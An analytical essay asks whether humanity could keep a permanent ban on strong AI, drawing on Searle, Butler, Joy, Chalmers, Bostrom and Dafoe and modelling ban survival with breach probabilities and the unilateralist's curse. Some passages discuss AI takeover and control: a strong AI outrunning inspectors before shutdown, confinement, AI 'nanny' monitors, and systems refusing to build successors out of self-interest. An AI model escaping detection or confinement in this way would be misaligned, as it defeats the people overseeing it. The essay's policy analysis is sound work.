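# Can humans reliably decide never to build strong AI?

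## What would it mean to decide never to build strong AI?

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human beings across most cognitive tasks. It includes superintelligence, which far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. Some of the world's largest companies are trying to build strong AI, and some people think that nobody ever should. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) worries about mass automation of jobs, concentration of power among the systems' owners, war between states that fear a rival will get there first, and loss of human control. He thinks many of these dangers would remain even if engineers learned to make AI reliably do what people want. A decision never to build strong AI would have to hold despite the large rewards people expect from it. Aguirre describes companies hoping for a sizeable share of the world's $100 trillion in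 yearly output, and enthusiasts who talk of curing all diseases and reversing ageing.

The phrase "strong AI" originally had a different meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. (Weak AI, which he did not object to, treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.) To attack the strong claim, he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols to each other by shape. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program has nothing more than he has in the room, so it understands nothing either. One common reply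 is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and paper, does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it, leave the room, and still not understand Chinese.

Who wins this argument hardly matters for a ban. In Searle's thought experiment, nobody outside the room can tell real understanding from imitation, so an inspector couldn't either. And a machine with no mind in his sense might still outdo its makers at science or war. The definition at the top therefore mentions performance and leaves out consciousness.

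Performance is also hard to define. "Human-level" leaves open which humans and which abilities, as Aguirre points out, and existing systems already beat people at some things while trailing them at others. He prefers to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the top human level. This is more precise, but it also draws the line in a different place. A system that could do nearly any cognitive task, but only under constant human direction, would be strong AI by the broad definition but not full AGI by Aguirre's. The broad definition is good enough for asking whether humans could keep to a refusal, but anyone drafting a law would have to choose between the two.

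### Who decides when "humanity" decides

Aguirre writes that "humanity must decide" how far to go with AI. A quarter of a century earlier, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, wondered what would follow "if we could agree, as a species" on where we were headed. Humanity has no procedure for making such a decision, though it is hard to discuss the subject without talking as if it did. The world has no common election or legislature, and nobody can sign on behalf of the species. Someone who says that humanity could decide against strong AI must mean something more ordinary.

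Deciding never to build strong AI may mean that nearly everyone is unwilling to build it. Aguirre, an advocate on the issue, says polls show that overwhelming majorities want slower development and do not want smarter-than-human AI that would replace them. Even if he is right, public opinion alone doesn't stop those who do want to build it. A minority could build it with enough skilled people, money and chips.

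People may also mean that states pass laws against building strong AI. Unlike opinion, a law binds people who disagree with it, but only within the state's territory and only until the legislature changes or repeals it.

In the most demanding sense, deciding never to build strong AI means enforcing a treaty on everyone. Treaties generally bind only the states that join them, so the others would have to be pressured to comply, for example by withholding trade or advanced chips, or as a last resort by force.

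Aguirre's essay draws on all of these readings, appealing to what the public wants, then proposing national rules on computing power and legal liability, and leaving international agreements for the longer term. That sequence is sensible, but evidence for one reading should not be treated as evidence for another. A poll in which most people dislike the idea of superintelligence does not show that their parliaments will forbid it, nor does a ban in one country show that other countries will follow.

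### How long is "never"?

Proposals to stop AI development also differ in when, if ever, the stopping ends.

A timed pause ends on a date. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre helped found, explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of products already on the market.

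A conditional prohibition lasts until certain conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition that lasts at least until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists early signatories as different as Hinton, an AI pioneer, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon. By July 2026 the institute was showing 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, and legislators had bills of their own.

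A permanent prohibition has no end date and no conditions for lifting it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is an example. It does not specify any discovery or state of the world after which its members may start making biological weapons.

These options differ in how much they require of people who had no part in the decision. A six-month pause requires nothing of the next generation. Under a conditional prohibition, the next generation must maintain the ban and judge honestly whether its conditions have been met. Until they are met, the ban is as demanding as a permanent one, and if nobody can ever show that superintelligence is safe, it will never be lifted. But people who lift a conditional ban after meeting its terms are still honouring the original decision, which isn't true of lifting a permanent ban, however good the reasons.

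It is unclear how many people hold the permanent view. Aguirre allows that people may eventually choose to build more powerful and more independent systems, once they have the science and institutions to do it safely, provided that humanity as a whole makes the choice deliberately. His prohibition is therefore conditional, although the conditions are very demanding and his subtitle, about closing the gates to AGI and superintelligence, sounds final.

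### Does the decision generalise?

If a generation does decide, in any of these senses, and means "never", its decision still has to generalise beyond the people who made it. A *builder* here is any state, company, group, person or AI system able to create strong AI.

A decision never to build strong AI could be limited in where it applies and, separately, in how long it lasts. If the United States and the European Union both outlawed strong AI tomorrow, a laboratory in a third country could carry on as before. Even if every government on Earth signed a treaty in 2030, the governments of 2090 would consist of people who had not signed it.

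A ban on strong AI may not reach every kind of builder. Rules aimed at companies with enormous data centres may miss a small group with a cleverer method. AI systems could also be builders, which is the strangest case. Joy thought that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be a small step to a robot that could make evolved copies of itself, and Aguirre observes that AI already contributes more and more to its own improvement. A ban that relies on conscience or fear of prison would not obviously restrain an AI system.

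A decision can do well on one of these questions and badly on the others. If every laboratory in the world had followed the 2023 letter, the pause would have applied everywhere, but only briefly. A taboo within a religious community may last for centuries but have no influence on people outside it.

### From *Erewhon* to relinquishment

The idea of a society giving up its machines is much older than the computer. Samuel Butler worked it out in some detail in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The book grew from "Darwin among the Machines", an article he published under the name Cellarius in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. In the novel, a traveller comes to a country about as advanced as medieval Europe. Its museum holds the rusting parts of steam engines, and a magistrate reacts with hatred to the traveller's watch and confiscates it.

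The traveller learns that the country once had all of this machinery but destroyed it about five hundred years earlier, after a scholar published a book against it. The scholar granted that the machines of his day were harmless, but he feared how fast they were improving while people stayed much the same. He expected human dependence on them to grow so gradually that people would never feel moved to resist, so he wanted to act while it was still possible. His side won and got rid of every invention of the previous 271 years. They reached that figure after arguing for several years over whether to spare a type of mangle (a laundry press) that was popular with washerwomen. A civil war followed that reportedly halved the population, and the victors burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics.

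Butler noticed two problems with bans that later writers have sometimes missed, though his satire isn't evidence of what real societies would do. During the story's civil war over machinery, the enemies of machines used every known improvement in weapons and invented several more, because they would otherwise have been at a disadvantage. About three centuries after their victory, when passions had cooled, antiquaries began to collect the surviving fragments and write learned accounts of what each machine had been for. They didn't want to use the machines, but they had recovered the knowledge, and from then on society went without machines only because nobody wanted them.

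Joy was serious. He had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist when *Wired* published his essay in April 2000. He said his unease began in 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil predicted that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle, who was at their table, objected that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy was still alarmed, and the dangers he later described do not depend on whether Searle was right.

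He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) and robotics, mainly because their products might copy themselves. One self-copying robot or engineered microbe can become many, while a bomb goes off only once. He also thought that individuals and small groups would be able to use these technologies. Building a nuclear weapon had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and "knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century largely in their own laboratories, but companies were developing these technologies for profit, so commercial uses would be hard to separate from dangerous ones.

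Joy proposed *relinquishment*, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected fleeing into space because it would abandon most people and might well bring the same problems along, and he rejected defensive shields because they would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they defended against. He did not want to end genetics or robotics altogether, and he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, which led to the 1972 convention. As he told it, the Americans reasoned that such weapons take great effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that invents them is arming its future enemies. To verify compliance, he wanted inspections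 like those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale, plus something like a Hippocratic oath for scientists and engineers, who would need the courage to expose colleagues who broke it.

Joy wanted relinquishment because small groups could do the damage with knowledge alone, but the same fact would make relinquishment so hard to keep up. He partly saw this problem. He wrote that ideas cannot go back in the box, since anyone can copy them freely and nobody has to mine or refine them, and he concluded that people must act before the ideas get out. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better course.

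### Coherence and robustness

Two tests are useful for judging any policy of this kind, and a policy can pass one while failing the other.

A policy is *coherent* if the people who make it can state what it forbids and its parts do not conflict. The Erewhonian law meets the first condition fairly well. "Nothing from the last 271 years" is an arbitrary line, but a magistrate can use it to decide whether a watch is banned. Joy's proposal is less clear, because "too dangerous" and "certain kinds of knowledge" express a worry without specifying which experiments are forbidden. A plan to forbid strong AI forever and have strong AI police the ban would contradict itself. So would a promise never to build strong AI that also lets people build it once it is safe, and later generations would have to guess whether the ban was meant to be permanent or conditional.

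A policy is *robust* if it survives changes of government, of belief and of technology. Erewhon's ban had lasted five hundred years when the traveller arrived, but people understood the old machines again by then, so the ban rested on belief alone and a change of fashion could have ended it. Technology can undo a ban even when governments and beliefs don't change. Aguirre proposes hard caps on the amount of computation anyone may use to train or run an AI system. A numerical cap is about as coherent as a rule can be, but it stops working once somebody finds a way to build strong AI with less computation.

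## Why would the decision have to hold for every later builder?

Suppose that a generation bans strong AI, means the ban to be permanent, and keeps to it for as long as it lives. People who doubt that this settles anything reason roughly as follows:

1. Strong AI is possible.
2. Once people are able to build it, that ability will persist and probably spread.
3. One builder is enough to bring it into existence.
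4. Nobody can undo its creation.
5. So a permanent ban works only if every builder in every generation abstains.

A decision never to build strong AI fails if even one builder ever creates it. Each refusal covers only the builder who makes it, and only while that builder sticks to it, so every new government, company and generation of engineers has to make the same decision again.

But one person can break any prohibition. A law against theft can still work when someone steals, because courts can punish the thief and return the goods. Strong AI would be different only if nobody could put things right after someone built it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that creating strong AI is irreversible, which is also the hardest premise to assess.

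People can abstain from building strong AI without agreeing with the original decision. Most people who will ever live will abstain because they have neither the skill nor the money to build it, and some of the rest will abstain because the police stop them. So the conclusion requires only that each later builder be unwilling to build, unable to build, or stopped by someone else.

### Chalmers on defeaters

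Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a philosopher's account of what could get in the way. Bans were not his main subject. He wanted to know whether machines more intelligent than people would design machines more intelligent still, and so on upwards, an idea he took from the statistician I. J. Good. He writes "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he imagines as being at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument is short:

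1. Unless there are defeaters, somebody will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless there are defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, unless there are defeaters.
4. So, "absent defeaters", superintelligence will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A *defeater* is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He keeps the definition narrow because, if any obstacle to superintelligence counted as a defeater, he would only be claiming that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

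Chalmers assumes that people who can do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Defeaters, the things that could stop them, are therefore either situational or motivational. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are cases where builders don't want to build, or where somebody wants to prevent it and does. Chalmers counts active prevention by "legal, financial, and military means" as motivational. An engineer whose laboratory the police have closed may still want to build, but the closure depends on other people's motivation. A ban lasts while enough people with enough power want it, and they could stop wanting it without any change in the technology.

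Chalmers thinks that if something prevents strong AI, it will most likely be a motivational defeater, meaning that people choose not to build it or stop others from doing so. He finds it possible that most people will no longer want to build strong AI as it gets closer, and "entirely possible" that governments will prevent it. But he also finds it "not obvious that such prevention could be successful indefinitely". He offers little support for this doubt beyond a footnote about a discussion at the West Point military academy, where people expected that the United States would not hold back, because it would fear a foreign power building strong AI first.

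He also mentions that AI systems might decline to build their successors, a defeater that discussions of bans tend to leave out. People might design them to be unwilling, or the systems might be intelligent enough to see that a more capable successor was not in their interests. Either would help someone who wanted to stop short of superintelligence, but neither would help maintain a ban on strong AI in general, because somebody would already have built a system above human level.

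### Is strong AI possible, and will the ability last?

Supporters of a ban have little reason to dispute that strong AI is possible, since a ban would otherwise be pointless. Chalmers gives two arguments that it is possible. First, he takes the brain to be a machine, so if people become able to simulate its workings closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior, they will have built AI. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster.

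The evolutionary argument is the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may evolve extremely rarely. Any creatures who ask how rare it is must live where it did evolve, so they can infer little from their own existence about how hard it was. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers accepted that such doubts were serious enough to give evolution a secondary role, and he relied mainly on emulation. Another critic, Arkady Plotnitsky, suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate in any reasonable time. Chalmers responded by allowing three centuries: one to simulate individual cells and their connections well, one for whatever internal structure remained, and one for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Even a very slow route to strong AI is a problem for a permanent ban, because the ban must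 still hold when that route is complete.

People could also lose the ability to build strong AI after acquiring it. A nuclear war could set technology back a long way, and Jesse Prinz, another of Chalmers's critics, suggested that humans may destroy themselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons before they reach superintelligence. Chalmers readily accepted this possibility, since his conclusion applied only if there were no defeaters, such as these disasters. Extinction would ensure that people never built strong AI, but it would not serve the purpose of a ban meant to protect them.

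Judging by history, abilities are likely to persist unless there is a catastrophe. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, describes technology broadly as useful information that people can pass on, and observes that it has tended to accumulate, so each generation starts from a more advanced point than the last. He thinks the overall pattern is unmistakable, although some regions have stagnated or gone backwards for long periods.

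Bostrom then makes a bolder claim, the *technological completion conjecture*, that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". He discussed the conjecture again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarizes it more loosely, to cover all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. Bostrom's wording allows for countless minor inventions that nobody ever develops.

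If the conjecture is true and strong AI counts as an important basic capability, a permanent ban seems bound to fail unless science stops. Stopping science would take something close to what the machine-breakers did in Erewhon, where they burned every treatise on mechanics. But using the conjecture this way has problems.

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A successful permanent ban on strong AI would be an example of the second. So anyone who cites the conjecture to show that no ban can last is assuming what they need to prove.

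The reasons he gives for the conjecture also apply better to neglected technologies than to banned ones. He argues that if funders ignore a line of research, people will still get the capability eventually, either by an indirect route or because general progress makes the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". This is a good reason to expect strong AI to become easier to build even under a ban, as long as other science continues. But under a ban, unlike with neglect, someone is trying to stop that tiny effort, and whether they succeed depends on politics and policing as well as on how easy the technology has become.

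Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that people will use it in any particular way, or at all. A society might know how to build strong AI and not build it. It is a little unclear how far this helps, because "capability" could mean either knowing how to make such a machine or being able to use the machine's abilities, which requires making it. If it means knowing how, the conjecture supports the premise that the ability to build will persist and spread, but leaves open whether anyone will build.

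### When competition makes refusal costly

Bostrom's conjecture covers the long run in general, so it does not identify when a society could refuse a technology. The political scientist Allan Dafoe addressed this question in 2015 in his work on technological determinism, the family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Dafoe saw some merit in these views, although critics mostly use the term as an insult. He thought determinists and their opponents could both be right, depending mainly on the scale at which they looked. At a small scale, people argue, make choices and sometimes reject a machine, but those choices may matter less over longer periods and across many societies.

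To explain the large-scale pattern, he proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies compete for wealth and security, which restricts how they and their technology can develop. If a state turns down a technology that makes its rivals richer or stronger, it may have to reverse its decision, or its rivals may come to dominate it. This can happen even if no one is persuaded that the refusal was wrong.

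Dafoe's account is more useful than the completion conjecture for judging a ban, because it identifies something that could vary. If refusal is hard because rivals gain from not refusing, it should be easier where the technology gives little advantage, where the rivals are few and can watch each other, or where they have agreed to stop together and can enforce the agreement. Strong AI is unlikely to meet the first condition, since so many people expect it to bring enormous wealth and military power. The other two depend on what states do. A ban that binds every serious competitor removes much of the pressure that would break a ban in one country, but it has to keep binding them all for as long as there are competitors.

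The current strength of the competition is disputed. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that large commercial markets increasingly determine both economic and military performance, and that the United States has fallen far behind China and other countries in semiconductors, robots, drones and other industries. If he is right, a country that kept out of a major commercial technology would weaken both its economy and its military. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre disputed the idea of an arms race in spending, noting that AI is roughly 1% of the American defence budget. He described an "adoption competition" between the United States and China, in which the country whose organisations use AI better gains the advantage.

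The 1% figure is weaker evidence against competitive pressure than it looks. If commercial markets produce the technology, as Ferguson argues, armed forces can benefit from it without paying for most of it. Competition over adoption also puts pressure on countries, since one that refused to adopt the technology would lose. Scharre's distinction does suggest that states could compete hard over the AI systems they already have without racing to build strong AI. If so, they would give up less under a ban on strong AI alone than under a ban on all AI.

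### Is one builder enough?

By definition, a single builder is enough to breach the ban. That breach may or may not end the ban for good or cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

Chalmers imagines a believer in the intelligence explosion who replies that motivational defeaters don't matter much. Even if many people and machines decline to go further, a single AI+ that greatly values creating still more intelligent systems would make superintelligence inevitable. Chalmers thinks this may well be correct if that system is the first AI+. If others already exist, they may be able to control it and prevent superintelligence. He says the answer depends on the motives and capacities of future systems, which are difficult to predict.

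His answer is encouraging for a world that already contains several AI+ systems, but much less so for one that has kept to a ban on all strong AI. The first breach of that ban would produce a strong AI with no others to restrain it. People would have to restrain it themselves, with only whatever weaker AI the law allowed. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence alone could permit somewhat less capable systems and use them as guards, but that would mean accepting strong AI.

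The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ system that would watch for further attempts to build AI+ and prevent them until people understood the risks better. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but saw a problem with timing. A nanny must be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, because it also has to be trustworthy in its special job. By the time somebody finishes a nanny at level n, somebody else will probably have an ordinary system at level n + 1, and the nanny will be out of date. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but he doubted that so much coordination was feasible, and "just one rogue breakaway project" could leave everyone worse off than if nobody had tried.

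### Can anyone undo a breach?

The claim that nobody can undo the creation of strong AI may mean that nobody can make people forget how to build it. This is largely true, and Joy said much the same about ideas in general. But any ban on something people already know how to build has to work despite that knowledge. After a breach, the authorities could still shut down the system and keep enforcing the ban, though enforcement would be harder because the breach would prove that strong AI can be built and might reveal how.

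The claim is more serious if it means that nobody could shut the system down. Strong AI would presumably be software, which people can copy, so the authorities might have to find every copy. They would also have to do it before the system, or whoever controlled it, became powerful enough to resist them. Suppose that they need a time D to detect a breach and a further time R to shut down every copy, and that the system or its owner needs a time E to get beyond their reach. The ban can survive the breach if

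D + R < E.

If inspectors take three months to notice a system and one month to act, they can deal with one that would need a year to get out of their reach, but not one that would need a week. Universal abstention is necessary only if some builder could produce a system that gets out of reach before inspectors can notice it and act.

Nobody knows how long E would be. It depends partly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, on some measure for which such percentages make sense. After 49 generations the latest system would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the humans who started the process. But suppose that there are diminishing returns, as in an example he considers,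 so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. However long this went on, the total gain would level off at about 21%, because

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

A system that stalled at that point would be much easier to contain than one that had grown a hundredfold, other things being equal.

The system could also be fast. In his reply to critics, Chalmers imagines a machine that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years. Even if it thought no more deeply than a clever human, such a machine could be beyond human control before an inspector had read the first report. Chalmers believes that returns are more likely to grow than to shrink, because small differences between designers seem to make large differences to what they design. But he has no conclusive argument for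 this, and he considers the proportionality thesis one of the points on which his whole case may depend. The irreversibility premise is no more certain than that thesis.

Builders might also try to confine a system so that it could never act freely in the world, which would lengthen E whatever the system's abilities. Roman Yampolskiy analysed this option in detail and wanted such systems kept confined even if they appeared benign. Chalmers replied that, as technology progresses, "it is probably inevitable" that someone will produce an unconfined AI+. This is more pessimistic than his earlier doubt about indefinite prevention, but he says it in passing, without arguing for it. Confinement also depends on the builder taking precautions, and a builder who has just broken a worldwide ban may not be careful enough to do so.

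Much also depends on who the builder is. If a small group built strong AI in a rented warehouse, the police could raid it, provided they found it in time. If a nuclear-armed state built it, other states might know within days and still be unable to make it stop, even if the system was docile. R would then be very long for political reasons, and the remaining members of the ban might start building too, to avoid falling behind. So a breach can be irreversible without an intelligence explosion, and a modest system built by a great power might damage the ban more than a more capable one built in a warehouse.

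The conclusion that every builder must abstain is therefore too strong, because a permanent ban can last despite a breach if others catch and reverse it in time. They would have to do this for every breach, in every generation. If a breach would get out of hand within days, every builder would still effectively have to abstain. If it would take years, the ban could survive some breaches, as other laws do, though each one would test whether people were still willing to enforce it.

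### Neither inevitable nor useless

The argument from later builders gives a condition that a permanent ban must meet, but it doesn't show that people will fail to meet it and build strong AI. Chalmers calls it "far from obvious" that there will be defeaters, which is a weaker claim than predicting that there won't be any. Whether a ban lasts depends not only on the number of opportunities to break it, but also on how likely a breach is at each one and whether that likelihood falls over time.

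Nor does it show that a ban that eventually fails is pointless. Bostrom writes that even if people eventually obtain every important capability, the results may depend on the order in which they develop technologies and on the laws and culture of the time. A reconstruction of his later book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, lists slower development of machine superintelligence among the policies open to decision-makers. It also describes his principle of differential technological development, which is to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones. This advice would make little sense if timing didn't matter for technologies that are eventually built. A ban that lasted eighty years would have failed as a permanent ban, but it would have given people eighty years to learn how to make strong AI safe, or to build institutions better able to control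 it.

People can also talk themselves into thinking they have no choice. Dotson, a scholar of technology and society, used research on how social processes lead people to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable to examine the enthusiasm for "permissionless innovation" (Dotson, 2015). The belief could still be true even if it came from social pressure. But a government that thinks strong AI is coming regardless has less reason to pay for inspectors or honour a treaty, and its rivals, seeing this, have less reason to honour the treaty themselves.

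## How unlikely must a breach be for a ban to last?

The *yearly breach risk* of a ban is the chance that somebody creates strong AI in a given year, if nobody has done so before. Nobody can measure it before such a ban exists, so the rates used here are illustrations, not estimates. The calculations count the ban as over at the first breach. If the authorities could reverse some breaches in time, only the rest would count toward the risk.

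Suppose that the yearly breach risk is always p. The ban survives one year with probability 1 − p, and n years with probability

(1 − p)^n.

| Yearly breach risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A ban with a 1% risk of being breached each year has a 90% chance of surviving any given decade, but it will more likely than not fail within 69 years. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the annual risk has to be about 0.01%, or one in 9,500.

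*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos 2017) uses nearly the same formula to ask how long a civilization lasts once many people are able to destroy it. If E independent actors each have a chance P of destroying it in a given year, it survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), and its median lifetime is about 0.7/(E × P) years. The formula works equally well for builders who might breach a ban. If a hundred builders each had a one in 10,000 chance of breaching it in a given year, the combined risk would be about 1% a year, although no single builder would look dangerous. For the ban's median lifetime to reach a thousand years, each builder's annual chance would have to be below about seven in a million.

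Sotos also let the number of actors grow. If the hundred builders increased by 2% a year, perhaps because building had become cheaper, the median lifetime of the ban would drop from 69 years to about 43.

### When can a ban last for ever?

If the yearly risk of a breach stays at p, however small, a ban is certain to fail eventually, because its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A ban has a chance of lasting for ever only if the yearly risk falls fast enough for the risks of all future years to add up to a finite sum.

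This is because 1 − p is very close to e^(−p) when p is small. The chance of surviving every year is therefore about e^(−H), where H is the sum of the yearly risks. The economist Li Gan applies the same relationship to AI catastrophes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), where a 1% risk each month adds up to 0.12 over a year and means an 11% chance of catastrophe. If H grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero. If H levels off, the chance of survival levels off above zero.

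Suppose that the breach risk starts at 1% a year and falls smoothly, halving every 50 years. The yearly risks then add up to about 0.73, and the ban has about a 48% chance of lasting forever. Most of the danger comes early. The ban has a 58% chance of surviving its first century, and if it does, it has an 83% chance of never failing. The odds depend heavily on how fast the risk falls. If it halved every ten years, the ban would have an 86% chance of lasting forever, and if it halved every hundred years, only 23%.

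If the risk in year t is instead 1/(100 + t), it also starts at 1% and keeps falling, to 0.5% after a century and 0.1% after nine centuries. But the ban is certain to fail eventually, because the yearly risks add up to infinity. It has a 50% chance of lasting a century, a 9% chance of lasting a millennium and about a 1% chance of lasting ten thousand years.

"For ever" is a strange standard, though. Suppose a ban's risk of failing is 1% in its first year, and 1% divided by n in its nth year. These risks have no finite sum either, so this ban is also bound to fail eventually. Yet it has a 93% chance of lasting a thousand years, and the chance that it has failed would take about 10^30 years to reach 50%. The finite-sum condition matters to someone who literally means "never", but for someone content with a thousand years, what matters is the risk that builds up over that time.

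### The unilateralist's curse

Sotos takes each actor's chance of acting as given. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how such a chance can arise even if everyone means well. Several agents can each do something that affects everybody, and each will do it if they think it would be good on the whole. Their judgements contain errors, so if the act is in fact bad, one overly optimistic agent is enough to make it happen. This becomes more likely as the number of agents grows, even if their average judgement is quite accurate. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

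One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt and to remind him of home. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, an initiative has a true value V, and each of N agents estimates it with an independent random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, then the probability that at least one agent acts on a bad initiative is

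1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the true value of building strong AI is V = −1, and each builder's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single builder then has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that at least one builder goes ahead is 58% with five builders and 97% with twenty.

These numbers depend heavily on how bad building is compared with the size of a typical error. If it is bad by two units, the figure for twenty builders drops to 37%, and if it is bad by three, to 3%. So if the case against strong AI were overwhelming and easy to see, a small number of well-meaning builders might all get it right. But with a thousand builders, even three units would leave a 74% chance that someone goes ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) makes an earlier version of this argument and proves that the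 chance approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, except where errors have an upper limit and the initiative is so bad that even the largest possible error could not make it look good.

The model leaves out self-interest, though a company might expect to profit from building strong AI even if it thought the world would be worse off. It also covers only one decision by each builder, so its results aren't yearly risks. If five builders each made a completely fresh judgement every year, a breach within ten years would be almost certain. But someone who thinks building is a terrible idea this year will probably think so next year.

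### If builders make the same mistakes

Builders' errors are unlikely to be independent of each other either. They read the same research and hire from the same universities, and they may all trust the same flawed safety test. Suppose that every builder's error has two parts, one common to all of them and one private, and that building is still bad by one unit. The chance that at least one of them builds is then:

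| Builders | Errors independent | Half of the variance shared | Errors identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 16% |

Shared errors make a breach less likely because twenty builders who think alike are, in effect, fewer than twenty independent builders, even though each is still wrong 16% of the time. But shared errors also make a breach harder to contain. With independent errors, when one builder breaks the ban, most of the others usually still support it and may try to stop that builder. With identical errors, all the builders change their minds together, so none of them wants to enforce the ban.

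A single event can also change many minds at once. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell no one, and Bostrom and colleagues find it plausible that others did the same. When war broke out, he decided that the danger of a German bomb outweighed his reasons for silence. A war or an arms scare could similarly change the mind of every government that had been keeping to a ban on strong AI, so years of compliance in calmer times would be a poor guide to the risk of a breach in such a crisis.

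Unlike shared errors, shared institutions can correct mistakes. If five builders with independent errors agreed to follow a majority vote, the chance of a wrong decision to build would fall from 58% to 3%. If they instead averaged their estimates and acted on the result, it would fall to about 1%. But if half of the variance in their errors were shared, averaging would still leave a 10% chance, because it doesn't remove errors that all the builders share.

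Builders could lower the risk of a breach even without talking to each other. In auctions, the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. Similarly, a builder who favours going ahead should consider that their decision matters only if everyone else has looked at the question and declined. Under some simple assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four agents should act only if they estimate the initiative's value at one unit or more. With V = −1, four builders who followed this rule would have a 9% chance of a breach, compared with about 50% if each trusted their own estimate.

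All of these remedies depend on builders accepting them, and an institution that includes nineteen of twenty builders still leaves the twentieth to decide alone. "The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of five nations that could each carry out a project to cool the planet. Four agree to abide by a vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. The paper also points out that if everyone merely obeys their own national law, the curse recurs between countries, because the country that thinks best of the project is the most likely to allow it.

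The curse can also prevent a ban from starting. If twenty states must all ratify a treaty, a single state that wrongly thinks the treaty harmful can block it. With the same errors, there would be a 97% chance that at least one state mistakenly refuses a treaty whose true value is one unit.

### Attempts and interceptions

Suppose that builders make a attempts a year on average and that the authorities stop a share s of them in time. The breach rate is then

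a(1 − s),

and if attempts arrive independently, the chance of getting through a year without a breach is e^(−a(1−s)).

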